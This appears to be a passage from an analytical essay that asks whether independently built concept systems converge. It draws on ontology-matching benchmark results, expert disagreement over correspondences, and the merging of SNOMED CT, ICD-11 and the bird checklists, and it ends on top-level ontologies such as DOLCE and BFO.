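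The two ontologies are not fully independent, however. An early round of automatic and manual comparison produced 830 correspondences that experts confirmed. The project then compared the ontologies in more detail, harmonised and extended them to some degree, and found 1,544 correspondences, which later corrections reduced to 1,516. Some of the increase must come from the more thorough search and some from the harmonisation, but Dragisic and colleagues don't separate the two. OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026) attributes the large number of identical labels to manual harmonisation. The 55% figure is therefore probably too high for two teams working alone. The original 830 would be about 30% of the mouse classes, which is probably too low because the first search was preliminary.

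Classes with identical labels can also differ in meaning. Both ontologies have a class called "capillary", and programs matched the two 87 times between 2010 and 2016. But the human class covers several types of capillary, and the mouse class corresponds to a narrower one, "Blood Capillary". Programs also matched a taste bud with a taste bud cell 52 times, although the cell is only part of the bud.

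Some of the programs' apparent mistakes are mistakes in the reference. It equates the human "Oculomotor Nucleus" with the mouse "interpeduncular nucleus", which is a different part of the brain. No program proposed that match. Programs instead matched the human term with the mouse "oculomotor III nucleus" 56 times, and the scoring counted this as an error each time, although Uberon supports it. Every program from 2010 to 2016 missed the same eight correspondences in the reference, and Dragisic and colleagues question four of them. They also found 62 pairs that Uberon treats as the same thing and the reference omits, including the two arteries above, though an anatomist would have to check whether Uberon or the reference is wrong.

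Matcha, the top scorer, proposed 1,485 correspondences in 2025. About 73 of them counted as wrong, and it missed about 104 that were in the reference. Because dozens of entries in the reference are doubtful, a program that matched every body part correctly might not score much higher.

### Conferences, in English and in translation

Scores on the conference ontologies are much lower. In 2025 the best program, ALIN, had an F-measure of 0.65, with a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.68. Matching identical labels gave an F-measure of 0.53.

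Much of the difficulty is in finding the right pairs to consider. In another track, the organisers let ALIN check its candidates with a simulated user who always answered correctly. Checking 554 pairs raised its precision from 0.65 to 0.90, but its recall only from 0.69 to 0.70. ALIN either never proposed nearly a third of the correspondences that people had accepted, or ranked them too low to check.

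The overlap is also modest. The original reference alignments contain 309 correspondences for 21 pairs of ontologies, or about 15 per pair, including properties as well as classes. Even if all 15 were between classes, they would cover about two fifths of the classes in an ontology the size of cmt (36) and a fifth of those in one the size of ekaw (74).

The comparison between anatomy and conference ontologies can't show that people converge more on bodies than on institutions, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would suggest, because the two cases differ in other ways. Anatomists have long had a standard vocabulary, conference organisers have nothing like it, and nobody harmonised the conference ontologies.

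The multilingual track, Multifarm, shows how far a score can fall when the concepts stay the same. Translators put the labels of seven conference ontologies into 12 other languages, and programs have to match, for example, a Czech version of one ontology with a German version of another. The reference alignments are the ones for the English originals. The best F-measure in 2025 was 0.44, by a program designed for multiple languages. LogMap's recall was 0.58 on the English ontologies and 0.10 on the translations. For a lightweight version of LogMap it fell from 0.50 to 0.004. (The comparison is rough, because the multilingual scores cover only the tasks that involve two of the seven ontologies.)

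So a low score here doesn't show that Czech and German organisers have different concepts. A high score wouldn't show that they share concepts either, since every version is a translation of an ontology written in English. A smaller test in archaeology had a similar result. Programs matching two multilingual vocabularies had an average F-measure of 0.47 when given only the German terms from both, and 0.04 when given the French terms from one and the Italian terms from the other.

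The programs also did badly on complex correspondences, such as one that defines ekaw's accepted papers in terms of cmt's papers and decisions. In 2025, only Matcha entered the main conference test for complex correspondences, and none of those it proposed was right. A newer measure gives partial credit by counting the changes needed to turn a proposed correspondence into the correct one. Matcha scored 0.40 on cmt and ekaw under this measure and had the highest score overall, but OAEI (2025) suggests it led because it proposed more simple correspondences than the other programs. Under a second, similar measure, it scored zero on cmt and ekaw. So when two schemes express the same distinction in different ways, these programs will usually miss the match, and one scheme will appear to lack the concept.

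### What experts count as the same

The scores also depend on reference alignments that experts dispute. In Cheatham and Hitzler's survey, the 13 experts split seven to six on 40 of the 168 disputed conference correspondences and agreed unanimously on only nine.

Cheatham and Hitzler wanted to ask experts about 757 pairs, but the experts declined, so the survey included only the disputed pairs. For each pair, the experts saw the two labels and everything either ontology stated about them in plain English, then answered yes or no.

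All 13 gave the same verdict on nine pairs, and it was always "yes". Six of these pairs had nearly identical labels, such as "has an email" and "hasEmail". The other three paired "hasSurname" with "hasLastName", "hasAuthor" with "writtenBy", and "isReviewing" with "reviewerOfPaper".

If all 13 experts had flipped coins, they would have split seven to six about 42% of the time, or on around 70 of the 168 questions. They actually split that way on 40. The experts therefore agreed on the disputed cases more than chance would produce, but they were still almost evenly divided on nearly a quarter of them.

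Cheatham and Hitzler scored each expert against the reference as if the expert were a program, and the F-measures ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. The best program of 2013 scored 0.74, only slightly below the lowest-scoring expert, even though the comparison favors the experts. It assumes that they would have accepted all 141 undisputed correspondences and proposed no wrong ones of their own.

Lack of expertise doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Cheatham and Hitzler put the same questions to 40 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small tasks for pay, and the crowd was divided on much the same pairs as the experts. On the 168 questions, the F-measure between the two groups was 0.91, using a version that accounts for the degree of agreement. The ten people who did especially well on the nine questions with unanimous answers were no closer to the experts on the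 disputed pairs than ten people picked at random.

Whether two concepts count as the same seems to depend on what the match is for. Cheatham and Hitzler point out that an alignment for merging search results has different requirements from one for logical reasoning. Of their experts, 85% accepted "WelcomeTalk" and "Welcome address" as the same, 69% accepted "SocialEvent" and "Social program", and only 38% accepted "Attendee" and "Delegate". Someone ordering lunches can treat attendees and delegates as the same people, but perhaps not someone who needs to know who represents an institution. The survey didn't specify a purpose, so each expert had to imagine one.

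The contest now also scores programs against a version of the reference that keeps only the correspondences most people accepted. In 2025, six of the seven programs had a higher F-measure under this version, with one rising from 0.57 to 0.66. Some of the programs' apparent errors were therefore missed matches that most people also reject.

### Product catalogues

All the tests described so far treat two classes as either equivalent or not. A track that began in 2025 also records whether one class is broader or narrower than another, or overlaps with it. It mainly uses classification schemes for commercial products, which Liu, Hertling and Hansen (2025) assembled in *Benchmark datasets for ontology alignment with general relation types*.

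Overlaps are a more direct test of the natural abstraction hypothesis than equivalences, because the hypothesis implies that they should be rare.

Most of the recorded relations between GPC, a product classification from the barcode organisation GS1, and UNSPSC, a United Nations code for products and services, are partial overlaps. The reference for this pair lists 17,738 overlaps (90%), 1,627 cases in which one class is broader, and 255 equivalences (about 1%). UNSPSC is far finer, with 30,707 classes to GPC's 1,151. However, the average GPC class partly overlaps about 15 UNSPSC classes, so UNSPSC does not simply divide GPC's classes into smaller ones.

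Counting pairs exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because one broad class with an unusual boundary can produce dozens of overlaps. The data also don't show how much each pair of classes overlaps, so some overlaps may be slight.

The reference alignment between ETIM and eClass, two schemes for technical products, has 2,371 equivalences (64% of the relations), 1,016 broader or narrower pairs and only 291 overlaps. If all the equivalences are between classes, 82% of ETIM's 2,877 classes have an equivalent in eClass.

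That last figure is an upper limit. The published counts, which also appear in OAEI's *BeyondEquivalence* (2025), list classes and properties separately for each scheme but don't show which of them the equivalences connect. ETIM has more than 10,000 properties and eClass nearly 9,000, so properties could account for many of the 2,371 equivalences. This uncertainty hardly affects the other pair, because UNSPSC has only three properties and almost all of its 255 equivalences with GPC must therefore be between classes.

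The organisations behind ETIM and eClass have worked together for years. ETIM International announced an agreement with eClass to extend their collaboration beyond Germany, continue their existing mapping and look at aligning how they handle change requests. A later ETIM International announcement describes an official mapping of both classes and features, limited to the electrotechnical sector. The two organisations say they cooperate because customers who have to use both schemes benefit when they fit together. DIN (2013) also published a joint European study of GPC, UNSPSC and eClass, which aimed to make an initial mapping between the existing schemes rather than develop them together.

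The benchmark also pairs eClass with GPC and UNSPSC, so we can see how eClass matches three different schemes. The table gives these pairs and some others from 2025. The last column shows what share of the smaller scheme would have an equivalent if every equivalence were between classes and no class had more than one equivalent.

| Pair | Classes or terms | Equivalences | Share of the smaller scheme |
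|---|---|---|---|
| ETIM and eClass | 2,877 and 5,565 | 2,371 | up to 82% |
| Mouse and human anatomy | 2,744 and 3,304 | 1,516 | 55% |
| Two disease catalogues | 1,109 and 5,146 | 316 | 28% |
| Two cultural history vocabularies | 270 and 200 | 53 | 27% |
| GPC and UNSPSC | 1,151 and 30,707 | 255 | 22% |
| eClass and GPC | 3,459 and 1,210 | 251 | 21% |
| Digital humanities taxonomy and UNESCO thesaurus | 115 and 490 | 12 | 10% |
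| eClass and UNSPSC | 7,349 and 19,600 | 329 | 4% |

The two pairs with the highest shares are the two whose builders are known to have coordinated. For the other pairs, the share ranges from 4% to 28%. eClass has up to 2,371 equivalences with ETIM, the scheme it cooperates with, but 329 and 251 with the other two. Cooperation may explain the difference, but ETIM and eClass also describe similar goods for similar customers, and this shared purpose could produce the same pattern without cooperation. Either way, the subject matter alone did not lead the builders of product schemes to the same classes.

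Two schemes can have a low percentage of equivalences because they cover different things, even if their concepts don't conflict. Where the reference also records broader and narrower classes, much of the remainder can still be translated in one direction. A pair of grocery classifications has only 29 equivalences but 127 broader or narrower pairs, while the disease catalogues have 316 equivalences and 38 broader or narrower pairs. This difference would be expected if diseases were more natural categories than groceries, but it could also arise because doctors learn an international vocabulary of disease names and shops have no such vocabulary.

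The matching programs found almost none of the relations between GPC and UNSPSC. The best recall was 0.29%, compared with 28.55% for ETIM and eClass, where the best program also had a precision of 97%. A second scoring method gives partial credit by comparing the sets of subclasses that two classes cover. Under this method, the best F-measures were about 9% for GPC and UNSPSC and 40% for ETIM and eClass. OAEI's *Overview & Interpretation* concludes that existing programs cannot detect relations between concepts that differ in granularity or classification perspective. This is a weakness of the programs, but the relations in the reference also show that there were few equivalences to find.

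### Correspondences that contradict each other

Two correspondences can each look reasonable and still be impossible to accept together. Suppose conference ontology A contains these statements:

- A:Talk ⊑ A:Event
- A:Submission ⊑ A:Document
- A:Event and A:Document are disjoint.

Ontology B has a class Contribution for whatever people contribute to a conference, and it states that B:Talk ⊑ B:Contribution. A program proposes two correspondences:

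- A:Talk ≡ B:Talk
- A:Submission ≡ B:Contribution

The first correspondence looks obvious, and the second is plausible because organisers often call submitted papers contributions. Any talk in A is also a talk in B under the first correspondence, so it is a contribution. The second correspondence makes that contribution a submission in A, and therefore a document. But a talk is also an event, and nothing can be both an event and a document, so the merged ontology implies that there are no talks.

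A class is unsatisfiable if it cannot have any instances, and an alignment is incoherent if it makes at least one class unsatisfiable. Neither of these correspondences does this alone, so a program that assesses each pair separately cannot detect the problem. One repair is to delete the correspondence with the lower confidence. A less drastic repair here is to weaken the second one to A:Submission ⊑ B:Contribution, which allows some contributions not to be documents.

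Five of the seven programs in the 2025 conference track produced incoherent alignments. Out of 21 alignments each, Matcha had nine incoherent ones, Agent-OM eight, ALIN seven, and MDMapper and the lightweight LogMap three each. The full LogMap and LSMatch had none. One of the classes that most often became unsatisfiable was ekaw's Rejected_Paper (OAEI, 2025). Each of the five programs produced at least one merged ontology in which that class could have no members.

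A milder problem arises when an alignment creates a new relation between two classes of the same ontology. Alignments by five of the programs did this in a conference ontology called iasted, linking its classes for attendance records and cities. Such links are not always wrong, since the alignment may reveal a true relation that the designer left out. For example, six programs produced a new link between session chairs and speakers, and many session chairs do speak.

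These contradictions seem to come mostly from bad correspondences, not from conflicts between the schemes themselves. LogMap checks for contradictions and removes them, yet its F-measure was 0.64, almost the same as ALIN's 0.65. Against the older reference, which the organisers had not cleaned of such problems, both scored 0.68. If contradictions usually came from correspondences that people accept, removing them should have lowered LogMap's score more than this.

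The anatomy ontologies allow a similar check, because their reference alignment was itself incoherent until 2010. To repair it, the organisers weakened only two of its roughly 1,500 correspondences and removed one, and they added or deleted 24 subclass statements in the two ontologies. But a contradiction can appear only where an ontology rules something out, and the organisers added just 17 disjointness statements to the human ontology in the same revision. Even so, seven of the 11 alignments that programs produced for this pair in 2025 were incoherent, and the other four all came from versions of LogMap.

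## What happened when large concept systems were merged?

A merged system replaces categories under which people have already filed their records, so a wrong correspondence has practical consequences for them, rather than just lowering a program's score as it would in a matching contest. Many of the largest mergers have been attempted in medicine, where hospitals, insurers and laboratories constantly exchange such records.

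### What biomedical ontologies already share

In *A Systematic Analysis of Term Reuse and Term Overlap across Biomedical Ontologies*, Kamdar, Tudorache and Musen (2016) measured how much there was to merge in BioPortal, an open repository of biomedical ontologies, as it stood on 1 January 2015. After removing ontologies that were only parts of others, they had 377 left, with 5,718,275 classes in total.

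They distinguished two kinds of sharing, reuse and overlap. Reuse means that two classes are explicitly linked. The classes may have the same web identifier, one may cross-reference the other, or the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US catalogue of medical vocabularies, may assign both to one concept. Overlap means only that their labels or synonyms match.

To find overlap, they dropped 126 common words such as "of" and ignored word order, so that "muscle of heart" matched "heart muscle". They then followed chains of synonyms. If one ontology gives "cardiac muscle" as another name for heart muscle, and a second gives it as another name for myocardium, all these classes join one group. A group of n classes counts as n − 1 surplus ones, because a single class would have been enough:

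overlap = (classes in groups − number of groups) / all classes

With labels and exact synonyms, this comes to (2,485,478 − 759,571) / 5,718,275, or 30.2%. Explicit reuse was much rarer, between 6.0% and 8.4% depending on the type of link, and other ontologies reused nothing from more than 250 of the 377. The label and synonym counts also imply that about 43% of all classes shared a name with another class in the collection. The lack of a match for the other 57% is no sign of conflict, since an ontology of fish anatomy has little reason to share classes with a list of drugs.

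Matching by words inflates the overlap. When word order is ignored, "second phalange of the third finger" matches "third phalange of the second finger". "WAS gene", the gene behind a rare immune disorder, becomes "gene" because "was" is on the list of words to ignore. Some ontologies list chemical formulas as synonyms, so different compounds with the same formula can match. The spleen of a zebrafish also matches the spleen of a frog, though it is debatable whether it should.

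Chains spread such errors. One ontology lists "intercalated disc", a junction between heart muscle cells, as a synonym of heart muscle, which joins every class for the muscle to every class for the junction. Kamdar and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that groups held together by very long chains tended to mix different concepts. When they left out these groups, the overlap fell from 30.2% to 25.3%, about what they got from labels alone. They advise treating their estimates as an upper bound. But the method also misses some overlap, because it can't match two classes that have no name in common or find a concept that one ontology expresses only as a combination of others, as cmt does with accepted papers.

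Some of the overlap may not be independent agreement. Removing the classes that already had explicit links reduces it from 30.2% to 21.6%. Also removing apparent copying errors, where a developer took a class from another ontology but garbled its identifier, reduces it to 16.6%. For example, the top-level ontology BFO had only 39 classes at the time, but 101 different identifiers for them were in circulation. So nearly half of the overlap comes from classes with a known connection. Some of those connections are UMLS judgements that two classes mean the same, which editors made later, so the builders may still have worked separately. The unlinked remainder doesn't establish independence either, because its builders all drew on the same medical vocabulary.

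Developers also tended to copy from the upper levels of an ontology and seldom took its most specific classes. If two biomedical ontologies share broad top-level categories, copying is the first explanation to rule out.

### Gluing two ontologies together

In *What Is Ontology Merging?*, Hitzler, Krötzsch and colleagues define exactly what a merger should produce. They use a construction called the pushout from category theory, which describes mathematical objects by the maps between them.

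Let P and Q be the two ontologies and R the part they share. One map, r₁, locates each shared item in P, and another, r₂, locates it in Q. The merged ontology S comes with its own maps, e₁ from P to S and e₂ from Q to S. All the maps have to preserve structure, so a subclass must remain a subclass. S is the pushout if it meets two conditions:

- For every item x in R, e₁(r₁(x)) = e₂(r₂(x)). The two versions of a shared item become one.
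- Take any other ontology T, with maps f₁ from P and f₂ from Q, that also joins the shared items. There is then exactly one map m from S to T such that f₁ = m ∘ e₁ and f₂ = m ∘ e₂.

The second condition ensures that S joins items only when necessary. The map m can join more items together, but it can't separate items that S has already joined. If S had joined two items unnecessarily, there would be no such map to a T that kept them apart. Requiring "exactly one" map also rules out superfluous items in S, because m could send such an item anywhere in T, and there would then be many such maps.

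The total of 4,532 distinct concepts for mouse and human anatomy came from simple arithmetic on the lists of classes, but combining the hierarchies can force more classes to join. Suppose one conference ontology treats talks as a kind of presentation, alongside posters, and another treats presentations as a kind of talk, alongside welcome speeches. If someone matches Talk with Talk and Presentation with Presentation, every talk in the merged ontology is a presentation and every presentation is a talk. The two classes therefore become one, and posters are classified as talks.

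Hitzler and colleagues show the same thing with abstract classes. They use five correspondences to merge an ontology of seven classes with one of six, which should leave eight classes. Two of the correspondences reverse the order of a class and its subclass, so four classes fuse into one and only seven remain. Each correspondence may look harmless when checked alone.

The pushout takes the shared part of the two ontologies as given. Hitzler and colleagues stress that finding this part is a separate problem. A correspondence that a matching program gives a confidence of 0.7 must be accepted or rejected before the merger can start, and someone would have to decide whether to include the 40 conference correspondences on which experts split seven to six. The pushout also keeps everything in both ontologies and cannot determine whether one of them is wrong. In practice, people who merge ontologies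 rarely know the shared part in advance, and they often want to discard some of the content.

### SNOMED CT

The largest merger of concept systems in medicine began with almost no concepts that both sides agreed they shared. In the late 1990s, the College of American Pathologists owned one system, SNOMED RT, and Britain's National Health Service (NHS) owned the other, Clinical Terms Version 3, the last version of the Read Codes. The two systems came from different countries and branches of medicine, but their builders wrote in English and had learned much the same science.

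The owners of the two systems that became SNOMED CT merged them for reasons that had little to do with how well the concepts fitted. According to SCIMP's *SNOMED-CT History and Organisation* (2015), the pathologists wanted to turn a system used mainly in their own speciality into a general clinical one. The NHS had a terminology project that many of its own people thought a failure, and a parliamentary committee had criticised it in 1998. Late that year the two sides agreed to build SNOMED CT together and share the profits from licences, on confidential terms.

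The first production release, in December 2001, contained 325,857 concepts. SNOMED International's *SAME_AS* explains that the team began building it by creating a new SNOMED identifier for every distinct Read code, deliberately producing duplicates wherever both systems already had the concept. The team then looked for the duplicates, kept one identifier from each set, and linked each retired identifier to the one it kept.

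Polyotia, the condition of having an extra ear, entered the merged system five times. Three of the entries were labelled "Polyotia", one "Supernumerary ear" and one "Supernumerary external ear". Four came from the Read Codes, which therefore already contained duplicates. The team recognised two of the "Polyotia" entries as copies of the third and retired them before the first release. The other three remained in use until 2008, when someone noticed that they also meant the same thing.

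American and British builders each had a concept of an extra ear before anyone asked them to match, so people discovered this agreement rather than created it. It took so long to find because the names differed. SNOMED International accepts that the search may still be incomplete, and its editors also add new duplicates by accident. In January 2018 they created "Fracture of spine due to birth injury", although "Fracture of spine due to birth trauma" had existed since 2002 and was right beside it in the hierarchy. They retired the new concept six months later.

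*Saliva Ontology* (2010) attributes redundancy and inconsistent coding in SNOMED CT to repeated combinations with British material. This is probably partly right, but both sources had duplicates before the merger, and the editors continued to create them afterward.

In January 2001 the NHS decided to adopt the merged system, SNOMED CT, as its official terminology by 2003, according to Digital Health's *NHS Completes Alpha Tests of SNOMED Clinical Terms* (2001). Testers did not finish their first trial, on a sample of 8,000 concepts, until that September. In 2007 an international body founded by nine countries took over the system and made it free to use in member states. The body had 27 members by 2015.

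The merger lasted, but the older Read Codes also stayed in use. In 2015 the British centre responsible for SNOMED CT was still publishing two versions of them. *Recording COVID-19 consultations* reports that in 2020 doctors drawing up a list of codes for these consultations used only SNOMED CT terms with a Read equivalent, because general practices in Scotland still worked with Read Codes.

### SNOMED CT and ICD-11

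The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which countries use to count causes of illness and death. In July 2010, the WHO signed an agreement with the owners of SNOMED CT to harmonise the two systems, according to *Using Semantic Web technology to support icd-11 textual definitions authoring*. The plan was to build a common ontology from SNOMED CT's concepts for disorders and findings, and to connect the new edition, ICD-11, to it.

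Members of the joint group soon concluded that they couldn't just pair each class in one system with a class in the other. In *What's in a Class?*, Schulz, Rodrigues and colleagues blame "diverging ontological commitment", meaning that the classes in the two systems refer to different sorts of thing even when their names match.

In SNOMED CT, a disorder stands for a clinical situation, which *ICD-11 and SNOMED CT Common Ontology* defines as a phase of a patient's life in which a condition is present. A patient who breaks both bones of the forearm, the radius and the ulna, is in a situation with a fractured radius and also in one with a fractured ulna, so both classes apply. By contrast, the classes in ICD's statistical lists exclude one another and together cover every case, because statisticians must be able to add them up.

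Take 100 invented patients, of whom 60 have broken only the radius, 25 only the ulna and 15 both. Classes of the SNOMED kind give 75 fractures of the radius and 40 of the ulna, which add up to 115. A list of the ICD kind, with separate classes for the radius, the ulna and both, gives 60, 25 and 15. "Fracture of radius" covers 75 people in one system and 60 in the other. If ⊓ stands for "and" and ¬ for "not", the correct match is

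ICD:Fracture_of_radius ≡ SCT:Fracture_of_radius ⊓ ¬SCT:Fracture_of_ulna

This is a complex correspondence, like the one for accepted papers. It loses no information, because both systems record the same facts about who has broken which bone.

Schulz and colleagues argue that the codes in ICD-11's lists are best read as diagnostic statements. If a record mentions only a fracture of the radius, the patient will go under "radius", even if nobody examined the ulna. The code then means only that no ulna fracture was recorded, and the ulna may still be broken.

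*A Content Model for the ICD 11 Revision* explains that ICD needs an "other" and an "unspecified" category at every level, so that every case has a place. "Unspecified" describes how much detail somebody recorded, while "other" depends on which diseases the list already names. If WHO adds a new disease to the list, "other" covers fewer cases, even though the patients are the same. Medical research alone would therefore not lead someone building a separate classification to the same "other".

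ICD's single hierarchy causes a further mismatch. Rheumatic mitral valve stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve after rheumatic fever, is both a disease of the mitral valve and a rheumatic heart disease. The slides *Queries vs. Classes* (2014) show that SNOMED CT places it under both categories, while in an ICD list it has to go under one, with an exclusion note added to the other. Cardiologists who agree on every fact about the disease could still disagree about which category to choose.

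More than a decade after the agreement, the two organisations were still testing whether a map between their systems was feasible. Between September 2021 and August 2022 they ran a pilot on hormonal and metabolic diseases, excluding cancers. Two people made each match independently and then reconciled their differences. They found an exact match in SNOMED CT for 59% of 637 ICD-11 entries. In the other direction, 32% of 1,893 SNOMED CT concepts had an exact match in ICD-11, and combinations of ICD-11 codes captured another 15%.

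The builders of ICD-11 had borrowed from SNOMED CT, so the 59% doesn't measure independent agreement. Even so, two fifths of one system's entries in a single chapter had no exact match, although the two organisations had a shared profession, borrowed terms and a formal agreement. The rule about exclusive classes can't explain all the gaps, because the pilot used ICD-11's full set of entries, from which WHO draws the statistical lists. The figure in the other direction was lower partly because SNOMED CT divides these diseases into far more concepts.

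Researchers who matched the two systems by name found that, in more than a third of cases, SNOMED CT's logical definition of a concept did not fit what its name suggests. In those cases, a map based on names would differ from one based on definitions, and both would be defensible.

### Mapping without merging

UMLS avoids many of these decisions. Its main component, the Metathesaurus, keeps each source vocabulary's codes and hierarchy and gives a common identifier to entries that its editors judge to mean the same. Diabetes mellitus has one code in SNOMED CT and another in an older American version of ICD, and both map to the same UMLS concept. In terms of the pushout, UMLS glues the classes together but doesn't require a single hierarchy. If two sources place a disease under different parents, UMLS can record both parents.

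The editors must still decide which entries mean the same thing, and names are a poor guide. *Ambiguity in the UMLS Metathesaurus* (2006) tracks the number of names that belong to more than one concept. It rose from 5,571 to 27,599 over six successive counts, more than doubling between two consecutive counts. In 2005 the name "other" belonged to 54 concepts. "Unknown" belonged to 36, and 33 of those came from one version of HL7, a standard for messages between hospital computers.

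This is to be expected from forms, since "unknown" as an answer about marital status means something different from "unknown" as an answer about blood type. UMLS was taking in new sources, some of which consist largely of such answers, so the increase doesn't mean that medicine was becoming more confused. But overlap figures that rely on labels can mislead, because a program that matched these entries by name would count dozens of false agreements.

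Naik and König-Ries, in *Multi-Perspective Ontology Alignment* (2025), propose to go further and link ontologies that nobody should expect to agree. Their example is water, which is a molecule in chemistry, a regulated resource in policy and a sacred substance in some religions. They would tag each concept with its discipline and connect concepts through looser relations than equivalence, such as one concept providing cultural context for another. They have no results yet. Such loose relations would also make agreement very easy to find, since almost any two concepts are related in some way.

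The disease ontology Mondo falls between mapping and merging. *Ontology- and LLM-based data harmonization for federated learning in healthcare* describes it as combining sources that include OMIM (a catalogue of genetic disorders), Orphanet (a database of rare diseases) and the Disease Ontology. These sources often cite one another, so they are far from independent. They differ mainly in how they divide diseases. For example, OMIM often gives a condition several entries, one for each gene that can cause it, where a clinician might see a single disease.

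Mondo's developers first built it with a program that assigned each possible correspondence a probability and searched for the most likely combination that was logically consistent. The program estimates the shared part, which a pushout takes as fixed, and it can reject a correspondence that looks good alone but would make a disease a subclass of itself under another name. Curators have since corrected and extended the result by hand. Mondo has a single hierarchy, but its sources continue separately and each Mondo entry links to its equivalents in them, so geneticists can still use OMIM's finer divisions.

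### One list of the world's birds

Until recently, ornithologists had four world checklists of birds, each with its own editors. In 2020, before a committee reconciled the lists, Christopher McClure and colleagues compared how the four treated birds of prey. Of the 665 species that appeared on at least one list, 453 (68%) were the same on all four. Each list had 528 to 580 of these species, so any one list shared 78% to 86% of its birds of prey with all the others. Owls accounted for two thirds of the disagreements.

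In June 2025 a working group of the International Ornithologists' Union published AviList, a unified checklist of 11,131 bird species meant to replace competing lists.

The older lists' editors used the same museum specimens, journals and system of Latin names, so their agreement is weaker evidence of convergence than agreement among four separate surveys of the world's birds would have been. Their disagreements are more informative because they remained despite everything the editors shared.

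Much of the disagreement between the lists was about how finely to divide species. Two populations of owls on different islands may never meet, so nobody can observe whether they would interbreed. Taxonomists instead compare their calls, plumage and DNA, and decide how much difference is enough. The editors of one list, which conservationists use, gave points for each kind of difference and required a minimum total to recognize a separate species. Editors of other lists judged each case on the published research. Two editors could therefore accept all the same measurements, yet one could count a single species where the other counted three.

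This pattern fits the natural abstraction hypothesis fairly well. When one list has one owl species where another has three, the three normally fit inside the one, as the hypothesis predicts. By contrast, 90% of the recorded relations between the product schemes GPC and UNSPSC were partial overlaps. The pattern fits less well with the hypothesis's claim that natural concepts form a discrete set. If there were a clear gap between differences within a species and differences between species, the editors would not have needed a points system to tell them apart.

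### What people disagreed about, and who settled it

Some of these disagreements are about facts. If one bird list treats two owls as a single species because its editors haven't seen a new genetic study, the study can change their minds. Only evidence of this kind can turn a disagreement into a discovery. It played a surprisingly small part in the medical cases, where, for example, everyone at WHO already agreed that people can break two bones at once.

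Differences in granularity are easier to handle, provided that people notice them. SNOMED CT, which covers organisms as well as diseases, once had a concept called "Northern barred owl". Its editors withdrew the concept because the name could mean either the whole species, *Strix varia*, or one subspecies, *Strix varia varia*. SNOMED International's *Ambiguous Component* lists this among several examples of codes with more than one possible meaning. Once each level has its own concept, people who need the finer one can use it without any loss to others. However, old records stay ambiguous. If a code for fluid in "the joint of the forearm" might have meant the elbow or the wrist, adding separate codes later can't show which joint was meant.

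Differences of purpose remain even when people learn more or draw finer distinctions. The same guidance discusses a code for complex reconstruction operations "on hand and foot", where "and" almost certainly meant "or". The heading works well for filing operations, but a researcher looking for every patient who had hand surgery can't use it, because some patients filed under it had surgery on a foot. The problem comes from their different purposes, since neither the person who wrote the heading nor the researcher is mistaken about anatomy.

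Finally, conventions are choices that someone has to make but could have made differently, such as which single parent category to give a rheumatic valve disease or what minimum score to require for a new species. An authority can quickly produce complete agreement on them. Such agreement is often useful, but it isn't evidence that the choice fits the world better than the alternatives.

The 2020 comparison of bird lists shows roughly how much the committee had to settle. The editors already agreed on 453 of the 665 birds of prey, so for these the committee only had to record the consensus. For the other 212 it had to choose, sometimes with new evidence and sometimes by adopting a threshold. If bird guides compared after 2025 were unanimous, their agreement would reflect the committee's influence as well as the birds themselves.

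SNOMED CT mixes the two in a different way. Its duplicate concepts had matching meanings before the merger, so the editors discovered those agreements. Whether doctors used the merged system depended on contracts and government decisions, and the NHS would have been just as committed to it if the two sources had shared half as many concepts.

WHO, which controlled ICD-11, and the owners of SNOMED CT had agreed to harmonise the two systems, but they couldn't make "fracture of radius" mean the same in both without making one of them less useful to its users. ICD's classes are mutually exclusive, which keeps its totals from counting some patients twice. If SNOMED CT had adopted exclusive classes too, a search for broken radiuses would have missed everyone who had also broken the ulna.

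## Do designers agree on the most general categories?

SNOMED CT and ICD-11 were hard to reconcile partly because a class stood for a phase of a patient's life in one system and a diagnostic statement in the other. Doctors can't resolve this by learning more about fractures, because the question is what sort of thing a class refers to. The designers of top-level ontologies, which contain only very general terms such as "object" and "property", try to answer such questions once, for every subject.

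Designers of a domain ontology, which covers a single subject such as anatomy, attach their classes to these general terms. If two conference ontologies use the same general terms, a program can detect that Acceptance is a continuant (a lasting verdict) in one and an occurrent (the committee's act) in the other.

We have some reason to expect designers to agree on the most general categories, because all of them have dealt with objects and events since infancy. But hardly any observation could show that a designer's general categories are wrong.

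### The main ontologies and their designers

Cyc, an artificial intelligence project that began in 1984, aims to write down the basic concepts and rules of how the world works. SUMO, which Ian Niles and Adam Pease presented in 2001, merged several existing ontologies into one. Most of the evidence concerns three other ontologies. Researchers in Leipzig started work in 1999 on what became the General Formal Ontology (GFO), originally for medicine. The philosopher Barry Smith and colleagues began BFO around 2002 to integrate scientific data, and many biomedical ontologies now use it as their top level. Around the same time, Nicola Guarino's group in Italy developed DOLCE, the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering. Borgo, Ferrario and colleagues (2023) say in *DOLCE* that the ontology aims to model a commonsense view of reality and has stayed stable for twenty years.

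These designers did not work in isolation. Guarino (2017), in *BFO and DOLCE*, recalls discovering the field through a book that Smith had edited. He and Smith began cooperating in 1993 and compared their approaches from the start of both projects. The first version of BFO appeared in a report by the DOLCE project. Most of the designers also drew on the same philosophical tradition, dating back to Aristotle. Their disagreements are therefore more informative than their agreement, as with the bird checklists.

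### A vase and its clay

Suppose a potter makes a vase from a lump of clay on Monday and somebody smashes it on Friday. The clay existed on Sunday and still exists on Saturday, but the vase exists only in between. One thing can't both exist and not exist on Sunday, so DOLCE's designers treat the vase and the clay as two things that occupy the same space from Monday to Friday, and say that the clay constitutes the vase.

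Other designers find this extravagant. If the vase and the clay each weigh two kilograms, the shelf under them still carries only two, so a program that adds up the weights of everything on the shelf would need a special rule to avoid counting four. One alternative is to say there is only the clay, which is vase-shaped for a few days.

Guarino notes that BFO has a category for collections, such as a pile of bricks, but apparently none for amounts of matter, and that it includes no account of how the bricks relate to the house they form.

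Even a single top-level ontology can allow several ways to categorize the same thing. The teams behind seven ontologies each modelled a wooden table that gets a new leg and is later demolished, leaving only the wood. *Foundational ontologies in action*, the introduction to their papers, lists five ways to read this story. On one reading, the table and the wood are distinct things whose relationship changes. On another, the table is a process with a regular pattern. Most of the seven ontologies allow more than one reading.

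### Objects that persist and objects with temporal parts

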